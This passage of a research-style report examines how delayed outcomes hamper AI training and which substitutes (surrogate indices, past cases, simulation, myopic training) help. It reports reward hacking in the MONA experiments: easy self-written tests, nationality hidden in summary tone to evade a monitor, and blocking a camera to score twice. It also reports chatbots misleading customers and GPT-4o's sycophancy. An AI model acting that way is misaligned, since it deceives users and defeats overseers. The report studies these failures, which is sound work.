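If an advertisement has a fixed chance of attracting a click, a late result is as informative as a prompt one. The learner is only missing its latest 99 results at any time, which reduces its total clicks by a fixed amount.

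An adversary can make late results useless by keeping the outcomes the same for 100 choices and then changing them. No result from a block arrives in time to improve another choice in that block, so each block is in effect a single choice with 100 times as much at stake. The learner's 10,000 choices therefore amount to 100 large ones. The limit for 100 choices at the original stakes is 10, so the limit here is 100 times that, or 1,000.

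Joulani and colleagues achieve the adversarial limit by running several copies of the learner that take turns, enough that each one has the result of its last choice before it makes another. With a delay of 99, this takes 100 copies, so each one learns from only 1% of the data.

Joulani and colleagues generalised this method from work by Weinberger and Ordentlich, who proved that no method does better when the delay is fixed and the learner eventually finds out how every option would have done. Joulani and colleagues did not know whether their limit is also the best possible when the learner sees only the result of the option it chose, as with advertisements.

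Most work falls between the two cases. People's response to a statin changes little from year to year, so old results stay useful. Fraudsters change their methods when banks catch on, so a bank that hears about fraud a month late is learning about last month's methods. The same delay is likely to do more harm in fraud detection than in medicine.

An additive loss is small only if the learner makes many more choices than the delay covers. A learner who makes one choice a day for ten years makes 3,650 choices. If results take five years, each arrives 1,825 choices late. With the same f and C as before, the limit is about 60 with immediate results, nearly 1,900 with late results and random outcomes, and about 2,600 with late results and an adversary. In both late cases, the learner makes half of the choices before seeing any result.

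### Many cases but few corrections

A developer with slow feedback can collect as many results as one with fast feedback but has fewer chances to revise the system in response. Suppose two developers each handle 3.65 million cases over a decade. The first handles 1,000 cases a day, learns each outcome after a day, and can revise the system about 3,650 times, each time using the results of the previous version. The second learns each outcome after five years, so this developer handles 1.825 million cases, waits, revises the system once, and handles another 1.825 million, whose outcomes arrive as the decade ends.

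Both developers finish with 3.65 million results, so they can answer a fixed question, such as whether a drug works, with about the same precision. But the developer with slow feedback has tested only one revision.

Starting a new batch of cases every day doesn't solve this. Results would arrive daily from the sixth year onwards, but each would concern a decision made five years earlier. If each version had to learn from the results of the one before, there could be at most two versions in a row. Joulani and colleagues' method would have the same limit, with 1,826 copies of the learner each making about two choices.

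Extra cases can sometimes make up for missing rounds of feedback. Suppose researchers are looking for the lowest effective dose among a million possible doses, and a test shows without error whether a dose is high enough. If they test one dose at a time, they need about 20 tests, because each test halves the range. With only two rounds, they need about 2,000 tests, 100 times as many. They could try 1,000 evenly spaced doses and then the 1,000 doses in the gap where the answer must lie. With one round, they would have to test almost all of the million doses.

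This works because the researchers can list every dose in advance. In reinforcement learning, the attempts a model makes depend on what it has already learned. If a new model finds a good strategy once in a million attempts, and each round of training makes this ten times as likely, the model will find the strategy nearly every time after six rounds. That takes six days if each round's results arrive in a day, and 30 years if they take five years. The developer could instead make a billion attempts in the first round, which would find the strategy about 1,000 times. But a billion attempts is not feasible when each one is a patient's treatment or an investment.

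Delayed feedback limits how many rounds of learning people get, as it does for machines, and people also see far fewer cases. A venture capitalist whose investments take ten years to resolve gets about three rounds in a 30-year career. An AI system can learn much more from each round because it can learn from the cases of thousands of users.

Lending shows that slow results can be enough to learn from when there are many of them. A personal loan may take years to go bad, but a bank can fit a statistical model to thousands of past loans. Kahneman and Klein write that such methods have largely replaced loan officers' judgement, making decisions fairer and faster and lowering costs. They also cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgements with mechanical ones. The mechanical judgements were better in 63 studies, about as good in 65 and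 worse in eight. Statistical methods have an advantage when cues are weak, because they are more likely than people to find those cues and they apply them consistently.

Kahneman and Klein write that an algorithm needs a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of the outcome, and conditions that are unlikely to change enough to make it obsolete. The last requirement is harder to meet when feedback is slow, because conditions have more time to change before the results arrive.

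### Outcomes that arrive after the model has gone

AI systems also change while feedback is pending. During 2026, the reported time horizons of leading models rose from about five hours to about a working week as developers released new models.

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double ten times in three years and become about 1,000 times as long. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would become about 35 times as long. This suggests that when an outcome takes three years to arrive, the maker will usually have long since replaced the system being evaluated. It doesn't imply that a model would become 1,000 times better at prescribing.

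An outcome that arrives after a system has been replaced can still be useful, because it is evidence about the decision as well as the system that made it. If an old system renewed a patient's statin and its successor would do the same, the result is evidence about both systems. If the two systems would make the same decision in 95% of cases, the old outcomes show how well the new system's decisions tend to turn out in those cases. Nobody has seen the results of the new system's decisions in the other 5%, and only those cases can determine which system is better.

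A doctor who learns in 2029 that a choice made in 2026 went badly can prescribe differently from then on. If an AI model made the choice and has since been retired, its developer has to build the lesson into a later model, which may have different weaknesses. Developers could instead keep one version in use until they know how its decisions turned out, as a regulator might require for a medical product, but its users would then go years without improvements.

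## Replacing late outcomes with early indicators, past cases and simulations

When an outcome arrives too late, developers can use an overseer's forecast instead, as myopic training does. They can also measure something that responds sooner, train on past cases with recorded outcomes, or simulate what would happen. Much of the evidence about how these last three substitutes fail comes from medicine and economics, where people relied on early measurements long before language models existed.

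### Early indicators

An early indicator, or surrogate, is a quantity people can observe soon and use to predict a later outcome. For example, cholesterol is a surrogate for heart attacks. Statins lower it within weeks, and people with lower cholesterol tend to have fewer heart attacks. That correlation alone doesn't show that lowering cholesterol with a drug will prevent heart attacks, since the same healthy habits could reduce both.

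In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test. Prentice's criterion requires the treatment W and the late outcome Y to be independent given the early indicator S. So among patients with the same cholesterol level, those who took the drug must have the same risk of a heart attack as those who did not. The criterion fails if the drug affects the heart in some way that doesn't involve cholesterol. It can also fail if an unmeasured factor, such as exercise, affects both cholesterol and heart attacks.

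One indicator seldom captures everything a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They need old data that contain the early measures and the late outcome, and a new experiment that contains the early measures and who received the treatment. The method has three steps:

1. In the old data, estimate μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], the average late outcome among people with early measures s and background characteristics x. This function is the surrogate index.
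2. In the experiment, use each person's early measures and background to calculate μ for that person.
3. Subtract the average of μ in the control group from its average in the treated group.

If the experiment assigned the treatment at random, the estimated effect is therefore

τ = average of μ(S, X) among the treated − average of μ(S, X) among the controls

Suppose old records show that the five-year risk of a major cardiovascular event rises by two percentage points for each extra unit of cholesterol. Two months into a new trial, the treated patients average 3 units and the controls average 4. The researchers can then predict that treatment lowers the five-year risk by two percentage points, since 2 × (3 − 4) = −2, without waiting five years to measure the effect.

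This is right only if Prentice's criterion holds and the early measures predict the outcome in the same way in the old data and the new experiment. Athey and colleagues call the second requirement comparability, and they point out that researchers can't test either requirement while the late outcome is missing. If the drug in the example also raised the risk by three points through a side effect on the heart's rhythm, the index would still predict a two-point benefit, though the drug would do net harm. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a variant for cases where something unmeasured affects both the early measures and the outcome.

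### Job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence, a California programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside put 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. Over nine years of follow-up, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues held this result back and tried to predict it from the first few quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments. They estimated the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The table compares the index's predictions with the average effect up to that point, in percentage points.

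| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Index's prediction for nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The average effect over the first six quarters was nearly twice the nine-year effect, because the programme's benefits faded. The index came much closer to the nine-year effect because it used data from the other three places on how well early employment predicts employment years later. Its standard error was also 35% smaller than that of the nine-year estimate, since a prediction leaves out much of the chance variation in individual outcomes.

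However, nobody could have made this prediction after six quarters. The trials elsewhere ran at about the same time, so their nine-year outcomes arrived no sooner than Riverside's. A forecaster without the final results also wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough and one was far too few. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that researchers have checked against long-run results, for later programmes to use. Researchers would still have to wait for the long-run results once for each index.

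The index has done slightly worse in other trials. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested it on nine development economics trials of interventions such as cash grants and deworming, which measured outcomes 5 to 20 years later. It underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever prediction method they used. They suspect the early measures missed some of what the treatments did. For example, a cash transfer might help a child finish school by improving social skills that test scores don't capture. They suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound. They found inconclusive evidence on whether the error grows with the gap between the early measures and the outcome, so the study doesn't show how well the method would do for the slowest work.

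### Drugs that fixed the indicator and raised deaths

After a heart attack, some patients have many premature ventricular beats, extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers. Doctors regarded these as a warning sign of sudden death. The drug flecainide suppresses them, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1985 for a related rhythm disorder. According to *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the extra beats would reduce sudden deaths.

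*Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that a trial compared flecainide and a similar drug, encainide, with a placebo in 1,498 patients who had survived a heart attack. The drugs suppressed abnormal heartbeats. But according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, an interim analysis in 1989, two years after the trial began, found more deaths on the two drugs than on the placebo, and the investigators stopped giving the drugs. A follow-up trial of a third drug ended in 1992, also because of higher mortality.

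If the researchers had judged the drugs by premature beats alone, they would have considered the drugs a success. But the beats were partly a symptom of a damaged heart, so suppressing them did not repair the damage, and the drugs could trigger fatal rhythms. Premature beats did not meet Prentice's criterion because a patient on the drug had a higher risk of death than a patient on the placebo with the same number of premature beats.

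*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that doctors applied the CAST result too widely. Guidelines extended the warning to related drugs and to kinds of heart disease that CAST had not studied, and few CAST patients had received the now-common procedures to restore blood flow. Even an observed late outcome settles the question only for similar cases.

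### Cancer drugs approved early

The FDA's accelerated approval programme uses early indicators on a large scale. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a measure likely to predict real benefit, such as tumour size. The company must then run trials to confirm the benefit.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* covers 90 uses of cancer drugs that received early approval from the FDA between 2012 and 2020. The benefit had been confirmed for 51, trials were still running for 23, and 16 approvals had been withdrawn. There was evidence that the drug helped patients live longer for only 27 uses. There was no such evidence for 30, and the answer was unknown for 33. At least 24 of the 51 confirmed uses were therefore confirmed without evidence of longer survival. This can happen because a confirmatory trial may itself use a quicker measure, such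 as the time until the cancer grows again.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 1992 to 2022. Of 102 confirmatory trials, 34 showed a significant change in survival. Quality of life improved significantly in 14 of the 35 trials that reported it.

These counts don't mean that two thirds of the drugs failed, because a trial may be too small to detect a modest gain in survival, and control patients may switch to the new drug when their cancer progresses, which hides its effect. The programme also gave patients the useful drugs earlier. The median time from accelerated to full approval was 2.15 years for drugs whose confirmatory trial showed a survival benefit and 3.70 years for those whose trial did not. But a developer who trained an AI system to choose cancer drugs by their effect on tumour size would be relying on an indicator whose link with survival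 often remains unproven years later.

Internet companies have had better results, over much shorter delays. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that a change to a website seldom has opposite effects in the short and long run. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies usually stop an obviously bad change within days, so they rarely see its long-run effects.

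### Training on questions with known answers

Past cases let a developer score a model's predictions without waiting, because the outcomes are already known. Suppose people asked in 2024 whether a company would go bankrupt within a year. In 2026, a developer can show a model only what people knew in 2024, ask for a probability and score it immediately. The developer can train on thousands of such questions in an afternoon, even though each outcome took a year to arrive.

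Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* with questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. They took 10,000 questions with known answers, picked a random date for each from the period when betting was open, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was −(p − y)², the negative of the squared-error score used earlier for the rain forecast, where p is the model's probability and y is the result. In a second experiment they added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

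They then tested the model on 1,265 later questions. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| The trained model, combining seven forecasts per question | 0.190 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 |

The trained model's forecasts were better than those of o1, which is probably 10 to 100 times larger, but much worse than the market's. In a simulation that placed a one-share bet on every question, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39. A forecaster that is less accurate than the market overall can still profit where its information differs from what the price reflects. The simulation doesn't show what would happen if the model's own trades moved the price.

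Basic GRPO compares several attempts at the same question and divides each attempt's advantage by the spread of rewards on that question. A huge mistake then counts for little more than a small one, so training does little to discourage overconfidence. After training this way, the model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but some answers mixed English and Chinese or became gibberish.

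Old questions create a risk of leakage, where the model gets information from after the date of the forecast. It may have read about the outcome during its original training, or a news article may carry the wrong date. The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. If a researcher collects resolved questions in June 2025 and one of them is "Will the minister resign before the end of 2026?", the minister has almost certainly already resigned. A model could learn to answer yes to all such questions without knowing anything about politics.

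Turtel and colleagues kept only test questions that were due to close before they built the test set, and used another AI model to flag articles that revealed later information. Every forecast date in the test set came after the last answer in the training data. They trained the model on questions in date order and showed it each one only once, because it severely overfitted to the answers when questions were repeated.

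In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) recommend testing models on questions that were still open during training. This is the safest way to rule out leakage, but it means a clean test of ten-year forecasts takes ten years. They also describe FutureWorld, a system in which a model forecasts open questions and receives its reward when the answers arrive, so training also has to wait for outcomes. Another system trained on tens of thousands of questions generated from the news, but nobody had yet tested it with real money or in expert tournaments.

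Single outcomes are also noisy. If an event with a 30% chance happens, a forecast of 90% earns a reward of −0.01, while the correct forecast of 30% earns −0.49. Over many similar events, the correct forecast averages −0.21 and the overconfident one −0.57, so training on enough questions will favour the correct forecast. But Xu et al. warn that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it reasoning that merely rationalises what happened.

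### Old evidence and missing alternatives

Past cases with known outcomes are at least as old as the feedback latency. A model trained in October 2026 on prescriptions with five full years of outcomes has no data on drugs released after October 2021.

The forecasting results are weaker evidence about slow work than they appear. Some of Turtel and colleagues' questions resolved within hours, such as whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference that day. A developer can collect plenty of these from the past few months. Questions that take ten years to resolve are rarer, and the world may have changed a lot since people asked them.

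Decisions are harder to score against past cases than most forecasts are. A forecast about an election barely affects who wins, so the developer can score any probability against the same recorded result. But if a model recommends a different treatment from the one the doctor chose, the medical record doesn't show how the patient would have done on it.

The developer could look at similar patients who did receive the other treatment, but doctors choose treatments based on each patient's condition, so the groups may differ in risk. Suppose there are 1,000 high-risk patients, of whom 16% would have a heart attack without the drug, and 1,000 low-risk patients, of whom 5% would. The drug cuts the risk by a fifth in both groups. Doctors give it to 90% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group. On average, 11.9% of the patients on the drug will have a heart attack, compared with 6.1%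 of the rest. A model trained on these totals would estimate that the drug nearly doubles the risk.

If the records include each patient's risk, the model can find the true effect by comparing patients at similar risk, but not if doctors acted on an impression they never wrote down. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on how many advertisements the internet radio service Pandora should play. Estimates from ordinary listening data were often wrong, and some had the wrong sign, even with several standard statistical corrections. Old randomised trials avoid this problem because they assigned people at random, but they cover only the choices that somebody thought to test.

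### Simulated consequences

A simulator can, in principle, show what would follow from a choice nobody has made. AlphaGo benefited from an exact simulator, since the rules of Go determine the result of any sequence of moves. Developers of systems that advise people have to use something less reliable.

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), raters see a simulated consequence of advice before they rate it. When people rate advice immediately, they have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort the guess. For example, a shopping assistant that exaggerates a product's features gets a high rating from a customer who hasn't yet discovered the truth.

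In their main experiment, a customer chooses among three products and wants one with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see each product's price and features, but the customer has to ask. Under ordinary feedback, the customer rates the chatbot when the conversation ends. Under RLHS, the customer rates it after deciding what to buy and learning whether the product meets the requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations for each of three settings (shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses) and used them to train small open models.

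A score called true utility measured how well customers really did. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, so a customer who pays $1,500 when a $1,200 television would be suitable scores 0.8. Satisfaction ratings were rescaled to run from −1 to 1 for comparison.

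After reinforcement learning with immediate feedback, Meta's Llama-2-7B got an average rating of 0.97 and a true utility of −0.71. At least 71% of customers must therefore have bought something that did not meet their needs. When the model was trained with simulated hindsight instead, its rating fell to 0.41 but its true utility rose to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use a slightly newer model, Llama-3-8B, trained in each way. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the product they had chosen was suitable, and they could return it.

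| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The study used real people but fictional products and purchases. In the main training runs, another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the rater and the simulator. No outside authority confirmed that its simulations were accurate. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be perfect, because the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the simulated outcome as long as the simulator does not see what the chatbot told the customer. When the chatbot's own model served as the simulator, it was less accurate, but true utility still reached 0.12.

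This is good evidence that hindsight discourages a chatbot from misleading people. It is weaker evidence about delayed outcomes, because the television's features already existed when the chatbot described them. The customer only lacked access to them, so the feedback latency was close to zero. Liang and colleagues could also measure true utility from a list of features they had written.

A simulator of statin patients would have to predict future heart attacks, and it could use data from earlier trials to do so. A developer could simulate a million patients to reduce random noise, but they would provide no more information about the drug than the trials behind the simulator. If those trials left out people over 80, the results for that group would depend on assumptions, and simulating more patients would only show more precisely what those assumptions imply.

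Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the error from stopping a simulation early. If rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step and range from r_min to r_max, stopping after N steps misjudges the difference between two policies by at most γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, that limit is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.4 after 30. It doesn't cover errors in the simulator itself, which running more steps won't correct. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a model may not capture complex, multi-stage processes.

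### Why hard optimisation breaks the link

Each substitute predicts the late outcome well only in cases similar to those where people have observed how the two are related. Optimising for a substitute selects cases where its value is unusually high, including cases where that value is wrong.

Random error alone causes a mild form of this problem. Suppose an indicator equals true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Work that scores four points above average is then expected to be only two points better than average. Choosing the highest-scoring work still helps, but the expected gain is half as large as the score suggests.

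Optimisation can also make an early indicator less reliable. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks as an early indicator of sales. Suppose 2% of people click on an ordinary advertisement and a tenth of them buy, which makes two sales per 1,000 viewers. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from 6% of viewers, but only one in 100 of them buys, which makes 0.6 sales. An index estimated from ordinary advertisements would predict six sales. If one candidate in 100 is clickbait, a marketer who tests five advertisements and picks the one with the highest predicted sales has about a 5% chance of choosing clickbait. A program that tests 500 with the same index has a chance above 99%.

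Reinforcement learning is a large search of this kind. Immediate ratings may predict how well a chatbot serves people if the chatbot isn't trained to raise those ratings. But in Liang and colleagues' experiments, satisfaction rose during training on immediate feedback while true utility fell sharply.

Companies have seen the same effect on a smaller scale. Sigerson and colleagues report that Facebook removed several measures of content quality from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts shown, but after two years they were less active than other users. A participant in their workshop described a subtler case, in which users who were active on day 7 of past experiments tended to be active on day 60. Sending everyone a notification every seven days will raise activity on day 7 without necessarily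 affecting activity on day 60.

A model can exploit past cases too. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that predicts which of two research ideas will work better, and was rewarded for giving the correct answer in the right format. With reinforcement learning alone, the model consistently gamed the reward and produced incomplete reasoning, so the researchers had to train it on examples of complete reasoning first. A model can also exploit a simulator's fixed errors without influencing them. If a simulator is built on the false assumption that expensive televisions always last longer, a chatbot that truthfully describes every feature could still learn to recommend the expensive ones.

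Combining early measures can partly solve this problem. Athey and colleagues suggest looking at time spent on the seller's website as well as clicks, because an advertisement that raises both is more likely to sell something. The surrogate index can also help by weighting early measures by how well they predict the outcome. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a study of how to target customers, found that estimates from the index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Choosing whom to target by raw revenue over one to six months did not detectably beat the existing approach.

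Developers also commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from its starting point. This keeps the model closer to the cases in which the link held, but it limits what the model can learn, and a weak penalty may not keep it close enough. Liang and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning objective that includes such a penalty, and their model still learned to mislead customers when it trained on immediate feedback.

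The most reliable safeguard is to check the substitute against real late outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long experiments, and that an index works well only for changes similar to those used to build it. An online company can repeat this check every few months. For a model that prescribes statins, each check would take at least 2.5 years, and training in the meantime could take the model beyond the cases the last check covered.

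## Training on judgements given before the outcome is known

For many slow tasks, developers have no early indicator, past cases or simulator they trust. They can still ask a person or another model to judge each attempt as soon as it is finished and use that judgement as the reward. The model learns to produce whatever the judge expects to turn out well. It can become about as good as the judge's forecasts allow, but where those forecasts are wrong, it learns to produce work the judge rates highly even if that work turns out badly.

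### How much the judge's errors matter

Let V(a) be the average real result of an action a, and J(a) the result that the judge predicts. Training pushes the model towards the action with the highest J. If J(a) is within e of V(a) for every action, the action with the highest J is at most 2e worse than the best one. The gap can reach 2e when the judge underrates the best action by e and overrates another by e.

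Suppose a model advises a shop owner who wants to expand, and the judge predicts, as a score out of 100, how well the business will be doing in five years.

| Plan | Real result | Judge's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Open a second shop next year | 60 | 58 |
| Renovate the existing shop first | 70 | 66 |
| Open five shops now, as the owner hopes | 50 | 68 |

The trained model will recommend opening five shops, which is 20 points worse than renovating. The judge's errors do harm when they differ between plans, and a model that tries many plans is likely to find the ones the judge overrates. Overrating every plan by 20 points would do no harm, because the plans would stay in the same order.

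Even a perfect judge cannot know the outcome on the day of delivery, when the share u(0) of the uncertainty defined earlier still remains. This does not disadvantage the model, because nobody could have acted on facts that did not exist yet. The delay is a problem mainly because nobody can use the outcome to correct the judge until the results arrive. If the judge favours expansion too much and results take five years, the model can learn the same mistake from thousands of attempts before the first results arrive.

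### MONA

Myopic training, in which the reward for an action never depends on its later consequences, leaves all the planning ahead to the judge. MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, is the version that Farquhar and colleagues developed. Instead of the discounted sum of later rewards, the model at step i of a task maximises only

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where rᵢ is the reward the step earns immediately and Aᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step helps with the rest of the task. Training repeats three steps:

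1. The model takes an action.
2. The overseer scores it without seeing what it leads to.
3. The developer adjusts the model using that action's score alone.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best strategy if the approval equals the later reward that the best possible strategy would earn. They also prove that if the approval equals the later reward that a human expert would earn by taking over after the step, the model does at least as well as one that copies the expert perfectly.

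For example, an expert may usually open a project in a way that leads to a result of 60, while recognising that another opening would lead to 70. A model that copies the expert gets 60, and one trained with MONA gets at least 70. A third opening might lead to 90 for a stronger worker but only 50 for the expert. The expert would rate it poorly, so the model would not learn it.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, the test-writing case from the start of the report, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests and then the code. A language model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write easy tests. It earned more reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

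In the second environment, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning encoded the nationality in the tone of its summaries. Its summary for a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 cited a "very low debt-to-income ratio" as a strength, while its summary for an English applicant with the same finances cited "very little disposable income" as a weakness. Its score was higher than any model could reach without using nationality. The MONA model got roughly the best score possible without it, and its decisions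 did not depend on nationality.

The third environment is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Using data released with the original paper, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of games and MONA agents in none.

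MONA's benefit depends on the approval being a forecast. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues also had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the result as the approval. The model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries, because that led the fixed copy to better decisions. A forecast can also reward this behaviour. If the overseer used a prediction market to set the approval, traders might spot the hidden nationality, expect a high score and bid the approval up without telling the overseer why.

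The two language-model environments have only two steps each, and the researchers could measure the true quality of the work immediately. So the experiments show that MONA removes an incentive to cheat across several steps, but they don't test whether an overseer can foresee results that are years away. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as hard-coding the expected test answers.

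Farquhar and colleagues accept that the model also can't learn excellent strategies that its overseer wouldn't recognise, though ordinary reinforcement learning would struggle to learn them too when outcomes take a long time to arrive.

In practice, developers would probably train a model to act as the overseer. Heath tried this in the camera environment. Agents trained with his best learned overseer did not cheat, but they did the intended task in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% with a perfect overseer. He attributes the gap mainly to too little training, since his runs used at most 3,072 steps and the original runs used about a million. The result is therefore weak evidence about how good an overseer has to be.

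### Judging the process instead of the outcome

*The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun from the research organisation Ought, makes a broader case for judging how work is done. They distinguish systems that developers train on final results from systems that carry out a series of steps people can understand, with direct supervision of each step. Their examples of slow work include predicting the long-term consequences of vaccines, making policy and planning for institutions, where they say outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather.

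They point out that people already trust much work without seeing results from similar cases. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because it followed a well-understood plan and used well-understood parts. Archaeologists date the earliest stone tools from the magnetic minerals in the surrounding sediment. To decide whether to take iron supplements, a person could define the question, search for studies, discard those that are badly designed or cover a different population, and combine the rest. A developer could train a model on each of these steps with quick feedback, even though the effect of the supplements might take years to appear.

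A process can look sound and still be wrong. A supervisor in 1987 would probably have approved the reasoning for giving flecainide to heart attack patients, and a model trained on that approval would have learned to prescribe a drug that raised the death rate. The telescope's plan was more reliable because engineers had tested its parts and many similar parts. Confidence in a process usually comes from earlier outcomes, and it is weakest for new kinds of work.

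Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that end-to-end training almost always does better on any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. The pressure to train end to end is weaker for slow work because no final measure is available in time for training, but developers can still train on a quick measure that only roughly tracks the result.

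*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks for AI agents, concludes that rewards for individual steps help, but that labelling them for each new task costs more than developers can afford.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raises the more basic objection that a judge who looks at one step lacks the context the model has built up. Suppose a model designing an aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but the judge can't tell without knowing most of the design. Confirming that a step is reasonable isn't enough either, because the model has no stake in the project's success. The judge has to prefer the useful step to perhaps a million others that look much the same.

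Steps that gather information are especially hard to judge. If a model proposes to spend $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure about the rules, the judge can't tell whether it is really unsure. Byrnes expects training on such judgements to make advanced AI far less capable, possibly useless, though he thinks it may have no effect on the capability of present systems or even improve it. He bases this on his expectations of how advanced AI will work, and says that people with other expectations may reach different conclusions.

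His objection is strongest for long tasks, where the model has had time to gather much more information than the judge has. A statin renewal fits on one page, so the judge can see nearly all the information the model had. The remaining problem is that the judge may be wrong about what the drug will do.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the model had learned to please its users too much. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

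*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment of how this happened. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

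The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. The ratings were therefore part of both the training reward and the test of whether training had worked. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well.

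OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. However, much of the problem involved no feedback latency, because the flattery was visible in the answers and a test could have caught it before release. Latency matters more for the effects of the advice. Someone the model encourages to quit a job may press thumbs-up within seconds and regret quitting months later.

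Long-term satisfaction would reflect some of that regret, but it can only be measured later, and users can stay satisfied with advice that harmed them. Ratings given in hindsight, as in Liang and colleagues' experiments, come closer to measuring whether the advice helped.

### Better-rated care in Kenyan clinics

Judges who know more than the average user may forecast outcomes better. Two studies of AI Consult, an AI assistant used in Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, compared experts' judgements of care with what patients experienced afterwards. The clinics are staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship. AI Consult checks the patient's record during the visit, but the clinician makes every decision. It shows green if it finds no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may read and red for a serious problem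 that the clinician has to acknowledge.

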